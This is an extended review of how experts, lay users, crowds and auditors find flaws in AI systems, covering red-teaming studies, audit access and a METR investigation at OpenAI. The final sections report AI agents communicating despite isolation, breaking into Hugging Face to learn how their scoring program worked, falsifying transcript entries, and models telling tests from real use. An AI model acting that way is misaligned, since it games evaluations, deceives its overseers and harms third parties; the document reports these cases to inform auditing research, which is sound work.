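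The experts mostly wanted correct facts and explanations that would not leave the user with a lasting misconception. Lay users cared more about whether the answer was easy to use and well presented. The models proposed procedural checks tied to the immediate task. For a diabetic's meal plan, say, a dietitian might require that it not treat fruit juice as a free choice, a lay user that the ingredients be easy to buy, and a model that it cover all seven days. (People who have lived with diabetes for years may have expertise of their own, which the label "lay" hides.)

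Experts often formed their criteria when they read the prompt. After seeing an answer, all three groups wrote more about its contents, and their criteria became more alike. This suggests asking experts for their criteria before they read any answers. A surgeon who has already written "must ask whether the pain comes from the knee at all" is less likely to get drawn into comparing seven knee operations. However, the study is qualitative and doesn't measure how many flaws each group's criteria would catch.

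Experts also have blind spots when they read answers about their own work. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, used Mixtral, an older open model, to build a system that answered questions about scientific papers. Two scientists asked it 68 questions about papers they had written and commented on every answer. In one answer, the system took the "BVI" in "BVI noise" to mean "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction", and gave a coherent explanation based on that mistake, which a reader from another field could easily have believed.

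The scientists and the system's developer then labelled the errors. Of the 49 labels they used, 20 came from both sides, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. The developer's labels were more about extracting information and handling different formats, and the scientists' more about scholarly quality and whether a reader might be misled. The 15 and 14 are not counts of flaws that only one side found, because the developer was labelling comments in which the scientists had already pointed out what was wrong. Some labels were also praise, such as "accurate".

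In a second round, ten other scientists reviewed answers about their own papers. Without prompting, all ten noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper. Only one noticed invented citation details, after seeing a mistake in their own name. The researchers then gave the scientists a checklist, and eight more found such errors, according to the paper's table (its text names only five). The checklist always came second, so looking again may have helped, but the second review turned up hardly any new errors of most other kinds.

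Some of the fabrications were crude, such as a reference to page 13 of a ten-page article. An assistant with the article open, or a simple program, could catch that, so it makes little sense to have a senior scientist check for it.

### Showing known errors to experts and lay people

A direct test of expertise would give experts and non-experts the same outputs with the same planted errors. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes something close to this, in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification containing a contradiction, a security hole and an unethical surveillance feature. Only the programmer flagged the security hole. All three objected to the surveillance, and one of the psychologists gave the fullest account of it, including the buried option to opt out. Nobody fully identified the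 contradiction, although the programmer raised a related concern. These results are what one would expect, but three readers are too few to support a general conclusion.

Larger studies have tested either experts or lay people, but not both. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos from their own field, after the researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

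In *But it sounded confident*, 115 participants judged a chatbot's medical advice, some of it deliberately inaccurate. In the scenario where they did best, 76.5% rejected the inaccurate advice. For a rash, 58.3% rejected it, and for chest pain, only 41.7% did. In the chest pain scenario, 27% believed the inaccurate advice was accurate.

The two studies show that neither group is a reliable last check on its own. They don't show that lay people are about as good at this as experts, because the studies used different material, and a wrong score for a teaching video may be much harder to spot than bad advice about a rash.

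### Two kinds of expertise in one reviewer

The clearest measurement of what expertise adds comes from usability research. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, gave three groups the same printed record of a customer trying to transfer $1,000 through a telephone banking system. The first group were novices, computer science students with no usability training; the second were usability specialists; and the third were usability specialists who also had experience with this kind of telephone system. Each person worked alone, looking for violations of accepted design principles.

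| Average share found by one person | Novices (31) | Usability specialists (19) | Specialists in usability and telephone systems (14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| 8 major problems | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| 8 minor problems | 15% | 36% | 59% |
| 5 problems tied to telephone use | 12% | 32% | 73% |
| The other 11 problems | 26% | 45% | 54% |

(The last two rows are averages of the figures Nielsen gives for each problem.)

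Five problems account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups of specialists. One was a menu that announced "one for account information" instead of "for account information, press one". The order hardly matters on a screen, but telephone callers hear the number before they know whether they will want it, and have to remember it. Of the specialists who knew telephone systems, 71% noticed this problem, compared with 11% of the other specialists and 3% of the novices.

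Nielsen chose these five problems because the gap was large, so the table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. But each problem has a plausible connection to the telephone, and the two groups were fairly close on the remaining problems. The extra experience seems to have helped people find problems specific to that kind of product more than it made them better reviewers in general.

Even novices were good at finding the worst problems. The most serious was that the system let customers enter all the details of a transfer before telling them they weren't allowed to make one. Among the novices, 68% noticed it, as did all 14 people with both kinds of expertise. Small groups also found many more of the problems than individuals did, and two or three people with both kinds of expertise together found more than 80% of them.

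The extra expertise in this experiment was in telephone systems, not banking, so it resembles a tester's experience with medical chatbots more than a physician's knowledge of medicine. Nielsen compiled the list of problems himself and added six of the 16 only after reading the evaluators' reports, so the list omits any problem that he and the evaluators all missed. He also didn't count false alarms. Still, all three groups examined the same material for the same kinds of problem, which wasn't the case in the medical workshops.

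### Scarcity, disagreement and overreach

Experts are scarce, and auditing can wear them out. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). The teaching experts got tired of repetitive tasks and worried about handing over their knowledge as training data. When the team ran short of expert material, it generated synthetic material, and it combined the experts' reviews with its own judgement and scores from a language model.

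These experts also struggled to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. The experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching apparently managed better, perhaps because a researcher interviewed each one about three specific scenarios. If so, experts may need someone to structure the task more than a course in machine learning.

Experts also disagree with each other, which can be useful when they are listing problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and language models assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. The experts generally named different, complementary limitations, while the limitations named by the models mostly overlapped. A second expert may therefore add more than a second model. Still, the models' answers covered most of the key points that three experts had made between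 them, at least according to GPT-5, which scored the answers.

Disagreement is a bigger problem when experts have to judge the same answer. How often they disagree seems to depend on the question. In Pan and colleagues' study, two physicians checked 200 responses for privacy breaches and disagreed on only four. At Stanford, where the categories were broader, participants from different backgrounds had different ideas of what was appropriate.

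Specialists may also share the bias they are supposed to catch. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, cites research in which surgeons were much more inclined to intervene than internists given identical cases. A knee surgeon might therefore be a poor choice to check an AI answer that recommends a knee replacement.

Mars's main argument about overreach is that experts reliably do worse than novices on problems that look like ones from their own field but have different causes, because their usual patterns seem to fit and they feel no doubt. For example, a cardiologist might confidently approve a wrong answer about a skin drug because the wording is familiar. The paper is theoretical and has no new data. One of its main examples, Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts' forecasts were barely better than chance, is weak support because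 political events are hard for anyone to predict.

Nielsen's figures partly test this. The usability specialists without telephone experience were experts working just outside their usual field, as Mars describes, and they did at least as well as the novices on every one of the 16 problems. This is evidence against the strong claim that experts reliably do worse, at least when the new field is this close to the old one. But overreach might show up mainly as confident false alarms, which Nielsen didn't count.

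Finally, experts may not know how to probe a model, but many flaws can be found without much skill at it. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that a health worker might plausibly make and that would break privacy law if the model complied. The models complied with 86% of them on the first, undisguised request, and with 67% when a system instruction told them to follow privacy law. Finding these failures depended more on knowing which everyday requests are illegal to fulfil than on getting past a defence.

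The outdated kidney formula took slightly more skill to find, because the models usually gave the right answer to a direct question. A clinician who asked only that question would have concluded that the models were safe. A professional chatbot tester might teach her in half an hour to request the calculation as well, but teaching the tester which medical formulas are out of date would take much longer.

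## Users, crowds and people affected by a system

A sickle cell patient can recognise an insult in a hospital chatbot's answer to an ordinary question, without having to get past a filter or know any pharmacology.

Companies often call people like her "the crowd", a term that covers three groups who know different things. Ordinary users come across failures while trying to do something else. They bring photographs, languages and problems that the builders never thought of. Paid non-specialists try to provoke failures. They may have no special knowledge of the system or its subject, but a company can hire hundreds of them, and they don't share the builders' assumptions. People harmed by a failure can recognise slights that others miss, and they know which ones to test for. The patient is both a user and someone the flaw harms, and she would belong to all three groups if the hospital paid her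 to test the chatbot.

Ordinary users also have an advantage in numbers. If an error appears once in 100,000 conversations, a team that runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a million conversations with the public would produce about ten examples. But if only one in a hundred people who get the bad answer recognises and reports it, the company still has just a 10% chance or so of hearing about it.

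### The Twitter cropping case

Twitter used to crop large photos automatically to fit its previews. A model predicted how likely people were to look at each part of a photo, and the software cropped the photo around the point with the highest score.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise the face of a Black colleague. He posted an image of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two halves and got the same result. Another user put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the software might be responding to McConnell's red tie, so users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People also tried cartoon characters, dogs and different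 backgrounds.

Twitter said that it had tested the service for bias before using it. Shen, DeVos and colleagues argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) that the tests missed the problem because users did things the team had not anticipated. That is plausible, but Twitter didn't say in its statement what it had tested. The team may have thought of the right case but tried too few pictures.

Thousands of people tweeted about Twitter's image cropping, but few tested it. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 11,323 tweets from 10,160 people, 94% of whom posted only once. They classified the tweets automatically and found that 69% were mainly emotional reactions, 10% offered evidence and 6% proposed an explanation. The researchers think the emotional reactions mattered too, because they drew the attention that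 led Twitter to act.

Striking examples can't show a general pattern, since people are more likely to share a photo crop that looks racist than one that looks fine. One user recognised this problem and ran 92 trials with faces from a research collection, and found that the software favoured the Black faces.

Twitter's own researchers then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), using photographs of 2,788 Black and white celebrities. They joined two photographs at a time and recorded which person the software selected, with 10,000 pairs for each combination of race and gender. An unbiased system would select each group about half the time, but this one selected white women over Black men in 63.5% of pairs. It generally selected women more often than men and, by a smaller margin, white people more often than Black people. Users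 had been right about race but hadn't complained about the larger gender disparity.

The analysis also suggests why the 92 trials had come out the other way. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph without joining it to another, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. The score evidently depended on the rest of the picture. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, while the user had put the faces on plain white. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative. If it is right, the user's careful experiment and the viral examples were each accurate for the pictures tested.

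They also found that the software's last step could turn a tiny preference into a total one. If two faces scored 0.51 and 0.49, for example, the higher-scoring face would appear in every preview of that picture and the other in none. Users saw only the finished crop, so they couldn't tell how close the scores were.

A complaint about the same software 20 months earlier had attracted little notice. In January 2019 the news site VentureBeat tweeted a picture of two women and two men, and the preview cut off both women's heads and showed their chests. Yee and colleagues later checked 100 tall photographs of men and 100 of women. In each group, at most three crops missed the head, usually because the software had picked out something like a jersey number or a badge. They found no sign that it favored women's bodies, but they tested pictures of individuals, and the complaint was about a group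 photograph. On a platform of Twitter's size, even three bad crops in a hundred would cut off many people's heads.

Yee and colleagues concluded that measuring how equally Twitter's cropping algorithm treated groups couldn't settle whether a machine should choose how people appear. They recommended giving users more control, and Twitter removed the algorithm in May 2021.

Later that year, Twitter published the cropping code and offered a public bounty for reports of bias at the hacking conference DEF CON. Li and colleagues describe it as the software industry's first bounty of this kind. Its main contribution was to let outsiders run the model themselves instead of posting pictures and looking at the previews. Twitter also asked for a broader range of problems than users had already raised. After the contest, Twitter's researchers acknowledged that a professional audit can't foresee every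 problem. The bounty came too late to help the people in the cropped photographs, but other companies that use similar software could still learn from its findings.

### How often users find what audits miss

Shen and colleagues argue that everyday users are good at exposing harms that formal audits miss, even when they know little about the technology. They give some persuasive examples. In one, a product team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In another, Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. A team with no Persian speaker would have had little chance of noticing this error.

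The study's 15 cases show that users sometimes find what audits miss, but they can't show how often this happens. Shen and colleagues began with well-known cases they had already heard of, then searched the news and social media for more. This method left out harms that no user noticed and harms that a company's own testers caught before release.

Several of these everyday users were also experts. Latanya Sweeney, who found an advertisement linking her own name to an arrest record, was a professor of government and technology. Joy Buolamwini, whose face a program failed to detect, researched algorithmic bias. They got the idea from ordinary use, but established the pattern through formal audits that most users couldn't have carried out.

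Public attention is also a poor guide to whether a complaint is right. The table combines four cases from Shen and colleagues with Li and colleagues' account of the credit-card case.

| What users suspected | What later checks found | Public attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter's previews favour white faces | A modest preference, at least in joined celebrity photographs | Very high |
| Twitter's previews focus on women's bodies | Rare crops below the head, for men and women alike | Low |
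| Booking.com won't let a hotel score below 2.5 out of 10 | True | Low, though the company later changed the scale |
| Yelp hides good reviews of businesses that refuse to advertise | Not proven, and lawsuits failed | High |
| Apple's credit card gives women lower limits | A New York regulator found no illegal discrimination | Very high |

The regulator's finding may not be conclusive, since one journalist argued that its methods fell far short of a modern audit. A system can also treat women badly without breaking the law. Still, the Yelp owners got a great deal of publicity without proving their case, and the Booking.com guests got little even though they were right. Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Yelp owners' livelihoods were at stake, or because Yelp had a forum where they could compare experiences. Booking.com's guests could only complain in their hotel reviews.

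### Turning scattered reports into evidence

One good bug report may be enough to fix ordinary software, because an engineer can follow the steps in it and repair the code. A single wrong answer from an AI model may be a one-off, so developers need many reports of the same kind of failure, and then have to work out what the failures have in common.

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera, Druck and colleagues present Deblinder, a tool that uses such reports to find and confirm errors. They tested it on a program that judged, with more than 99% accuracy, whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. They showed some of the program's mistakes to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked why it might have failed. The workers wrote 163 reports, suggesting causes such as rimless frames or reflections.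 The workers didn't find any of the failures themselves, so the study tests only how well lay people explain failures.

Deblinder picks out the main phrases in the reports and displays them on a map, with similar ones, such as "frames" and "rims", close together. Ten practitioners, eight of them PhD students, used the map to guess at patterns. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected dark or tinted lenses.

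They then had to test these guesses, because the reports covered only pictures that the program had got wrong. A developer wants to know how often the program fails on thin rims, which is

error rate on thin rims = overall error rate × (share of failures with thin rims / share of all pictures with thin rims).

Suppose the overall error rate is 1% and 40% of the failures involve thin rims. If 40% of all pictures also show thin rims, the error rate on those pictures is 1%, so there is no pattern. If only 5% of all pictures show them, the error rate on those pictures is 8%. The reports can help estimate the share of failures that involve thin rims, but not the share of all pictures that show them.

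The workers could also find a real pattern but explain it wrongly. For example, the people with clear glasses might also have worn them low on the nose, and that could be the actual cause. Deblinder lets developers test an explanation by running the program on new pictures, or by editing a picture, such as darkening the rims, to see whether the answer changes.

Cabrera and colleagues then tested whether the findings could improve the program. They retrained it with 673 extra pictures, most chosen to cover the suspected weak spots, and compared it with a version given 644 extra pictures of a more general kind. The version with the weak-spot pictures did better at almost every size of the original training set, although the advantage shrank as the set grew. Few studies of AI auditors go on to test whether the findings can improve the system. The method depends on lay people being able to recognize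 errors, which nearly anyone can do when the task is to tell whether a man is wearing glasses.

People find it much harder to agree on whether a picture is harmful. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 students at an American university to spend 40 minutes looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their tool, also called WeAudit, could show the results of two prompts side by side. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Of the 164 reports the students filed, 74% compared prompts in this way.

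The report form asked what the student had seen, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected image would look like. Students could also tick a box if the report concerned their own identity. Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living read the results. They particularly valued the explanations of who would be harmed and why, and said they could act on such reports. But they were imagining how they would use the reports, and the study didn't follow any report through to a fix. Dozens of the reports were also hard to interpret.

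The students' reports were less varied than one might hope from a crowd. Of the 205 tags that named an affected group, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. WeAudit offered examples from earlier expert audits, and the students who looked at more examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried. But they often submitted close variations on what they had just seen, so some of the crowd's findings were extensions of what experts had already found. One student looked at an example about "professional hairstyles" and immediately reported a bias in "professional head-shots".

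Deng and colleagues also paid 84 crowdworkers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the images harmful. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. A company that relied on a majority vote would have discarded these reports, which are a large part of the reason for asking users.

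Practitioners in an earlier set of interviews had the same worry. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried to involve users in testing. They wanted users to find problems their teams would miss, and to supply evidence that would help them argue for fairness work inside their companies. They struggled to recruit people with the relevant background, and then to guide them without steering them towards problems the team already knew about.

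Discussion can keep some reports that a vote would discard, because people have to explain why they disagree. In the WeAudit study, 17 of the students posted 62 comments on each other's findings. Several practitioners liked comments that expressed surprise, and one said these showed which flaws would cause trouble if someone posted them on Twitter. This is an understandable way to set priorities, but it favours flaws that embarrass the company, and the flaw that the Booking.com guests noticed would probably have ranked near the bottom.

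### Paying non-specialists to attack a model

A company can pay people to provoke failures instead of waiting for complaints. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually well-documented attempt at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 American crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly", and gave them wide freedom in how to do it. The workers made 38,961 attacks. The models they attacked are long obsolete, but many of the difficulties with the method would arise today.

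About 50 workers produced around 80% of the attacks. A small minority of skilled entrants similarly dominated the later competition to attack AI agents. Most workers received a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some used a template that asked for an insulting term for a particular group, beginning with a particular letter, and varied the group and the letter. The total number of attacks therefore overstates how many different ideas the workers had.

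It was also hard to say which attacks had worked. The workers rated their own attempts and counted about 35% as successes. Three other people then rated a sample of 1,000 conversations. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement among the original worker and the three reviewers with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 with the ratings reduced to success or failure.

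Some attacks needed specialist knowledge to judge. Workers asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, but Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether these workers could tell a working recipe from nonsense. Someone without training in chemistry might mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one, or overlook the step that makes a recipe work. Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking organisations with expertise in each field to do such tests.

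The attacks also had gaps. The models' training data included Python code, but the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful programs. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found types of successful attack that were missing from the crowd's data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character. The staff knew the models and weren't working for piece rates, so this isn't a fair comparison of insiders and crowdworkers, but it shows that hundreds of people can miss a fairly simple attack in nearly 39,000 attempts.

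Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common subjects of the attacks. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about their background, 94 were white, 10 were Black and 1 was Hispanic. Because the workers were anonymous in the data, Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether people from different backgrounds found different flaws.

Companies have since used public red-teaming events, including one at DEF CON, to reach a wider range of people. These events may bring in more kinds of experience, but a mixed group may find it even harder to agree on what counts as harm.

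### Lived experience and its cost

People may be better at recognising stereotypes of a group they belong to. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images. The participants noticed that the images showed disabled people mainly as wheelchair users, and as sad, lonely and incapable. This seems obvious once someone points it out, so it is hard to know how many other people would have noticed it unprompted.

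In an experiment that matched testers to the group concerned, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that members of the stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did (*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*). Identity therefore seems to affect how people judge an answer. This doesn't show that members find more flaws, because they may have had a lower threshold for calling something harmful. With stereotypes, unlike code, there is no hidden test to settle whose ratings are right, and a company has reason to give extra weight to the judgments of the people affected.

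In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 20 people to provoke bias against themselves. The participants were students or graduates of universities outside Seoul, which South Koreans sometimes call by the derogatory term *jibangdae*. Employers may screen out their graduates, and the stigma extends to friendships and marriage. Many Koreans see university admission as a fair measure of effort, so an outsider may not recognise the stereotype as a prejudice. Each participant spent two to two and a half hours on the study and received $38.

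The participants used discrimination they had experienced to find ways to expose the models' bias. For example, someone who suspects that a recruiter rejected her because of her university might ask a model to rank two applications that differ only in the university. Kim and colleagues found that the work caused participants stress and negative thoughts about their own group. It also gave them a sense of agency, because they felt they were protecting others from harm.

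The study had no comparison group of graduates from prestigious Seoul universities, so it can't show whether these 20 people found more bias, or different bias, than such graduates would have. This also makes the psychological harm hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues measured mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after the session, but two hours of getting a machine to produce insults might lower anyone's mood. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers reported few negative emotions, so being the target may make a difference. However, those crowdworkers could choose their own subjects and were answering different questions.

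Kim and colleagues asked applicants to describe their own bad experiences with the stereotype. This ensured that the participants had relevant experience, so the results may overstate how much a typical graduate of a regional university would contribute. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, they excluded seven who showed possible symptoms of trauma. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that the results may understate the harm to the people whom the stereotype has hurt most.

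A fairer test would give regional and Seoul graduates the same models, instructions and time, and have a mixed panel judge the results without knowing who produced them. A third group, also Seoul graduates, could work from a list of stereotypes written by regional graduates. If this group did as well as the regional graduates, a company could ask the affected people for such a list once, rather than expose them to hours of insults.

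Deng and colleagues tested WeAudit on university students, partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities. This was considerate, but it leaves open how well the tool would work for the people whose experience it is mainly meant to draw on, and it means researchers learn less from them. The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed, and some who filed few reports wrote ones that the practitioners singled out as especially valuable. Researchers who do involve marginalised communities should at least pay them for the hours that produce no findings.

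## Access, time and incentives

Twitter's researchers learned more about its cropping software than users did, partly because they could see the scores the software used to choose each crop. They also had time to test tens of thousands of pairs of images, and after months of bad publicity their employer had a reason to let them publish. Some of the users who swapped neckties between politicians in photos might have made similar findings if they'd had the same access, time and permission.

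Much of the apparent difference between builders and outsiders could come from their access, time and incentives. If so, a company can help an outside team find more flaws by improving these conditions, without replacing anyone on the team.

### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send the system inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while answering), and lets auditors train it further. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as training data, code, documents, internal test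 results and help from the developer's staff.

| What the auditor may see | A flaw that becomes visible |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs only | The hospital chatbot recommends a wrong dose |
| Probabilities | It recommends the right dose, but a dangerous one came a close second |
| Weights and activations | It refuses dangerous requests but still has the knowledge to fulfil them, which a little further training brings back |
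| Training data | The collection it learned from contains hateful or abusive material |
| Code and logs | The retrieval code drops the second page of long handbook entries |
| Staff | The model misbehaved in a similar way for months during training |

Access doesn't fully determine who finds which flaws. A patient tester who sees only outputs might still notice that the chatbot never mentions anything from a second page. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never comes up in controlled tests.

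Casper and colleagues mainly argue that black-box tests can find failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If she can see only the outputs, she can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals and hope that she picked revealing questions. If she can also see the model's activations, she can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them.

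The example is less helpful than it sounds. A capable model almost certainly registers what a user has just said about politics, so this test would rarely clear one, and a failed classifier may only be a weak classifier. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect. They also concede that some of the best ways of making language models misbehave rely on people writing prompts, which takes no inside access at all. (Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access.)

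*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and stresses that it works for any kind of model, carries less risk for the developer, and shows how the system really behaves. That last advantage has shrunk because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could leak trade secrets, or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. Casper and colleagues answer that other industries have solved similar problems. Financial auditors, for example, sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties for breaking them. AI auditors can run their tests through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees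 may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

I find no reason in their paper to dismiss the objection entirely, though.

 some internal data that look harmless may be enough to reconstruct parts of a model, and nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, complete and secure all at once. Developers may also have less respectable reasons for keeping auditors out, since a close look could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

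### When deeper access helps

How much access matters seems to depend on the flaw. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model's internals each network could access, how many queries the network could make, and its size, which stood for computing power.

In the first of three tasks, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups:

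gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |.

Here the number of queries and the computing power mattered more than access, perhaps because small samples can hide real differences. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. An auditor who tests 50 of each will measure the 10-point gap with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 10 points, so she could easily see no gap. With 5,000 of each, the standard error falls to about one point.

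In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input. The auditor's level of access determined whether it could catch this. In the third, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. The first level of access to the model's internals helped a great deal, and deeper access added little. When the auditor had not trained on the kind of lie being told, more access did not always help, but more computing power did.

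The first two tasks used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues had built, and the auditors learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors rarely have. The results are therefore better evidence of which resource to ask for than of how much would be enough.

Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which researchers hid an objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but the comparison can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data, and only one team had neither.

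### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had full access to its own agents, yet Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know what they were doing. OpenAI had records of the agents' activity but evidently was not reading them.

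OpenAI then let three outsiders read them. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised, and transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

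| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Main kinds of message identified, but still unclear how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Order of events established, and falsified entries discovered in some transcripts |

The investigators also checked how complete their transcripts were. During the second visit, they searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. With the final set of transcripts, the investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent.

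This case is some of the best evidence that circumstances matter, because the team stayed the same while its findings changed. If the work had ended after the second visit, METR would have published without knowing that agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. But the investigators gained data and time together, so we can't tell from this case which helped more.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

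The investigators could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

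Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. This model had taken part in the incident itself. Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's shorter summary under the same title (2026). It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

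METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also said it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

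On the forum LessWrong, a critic commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved insufficient. Both are right, since OpenAI was generous but METR depended on that generosity.

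The terms of such visits are still in dispute. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions. A month later, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, again because of trade secrets.

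### Government testers

Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have found flaws that developers had missed. The main accounts come from the developers, who published them on the same day in September 2025.

CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but a team with experience in both cybersecurity and AI agents then developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem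 within one business day of being told about it.

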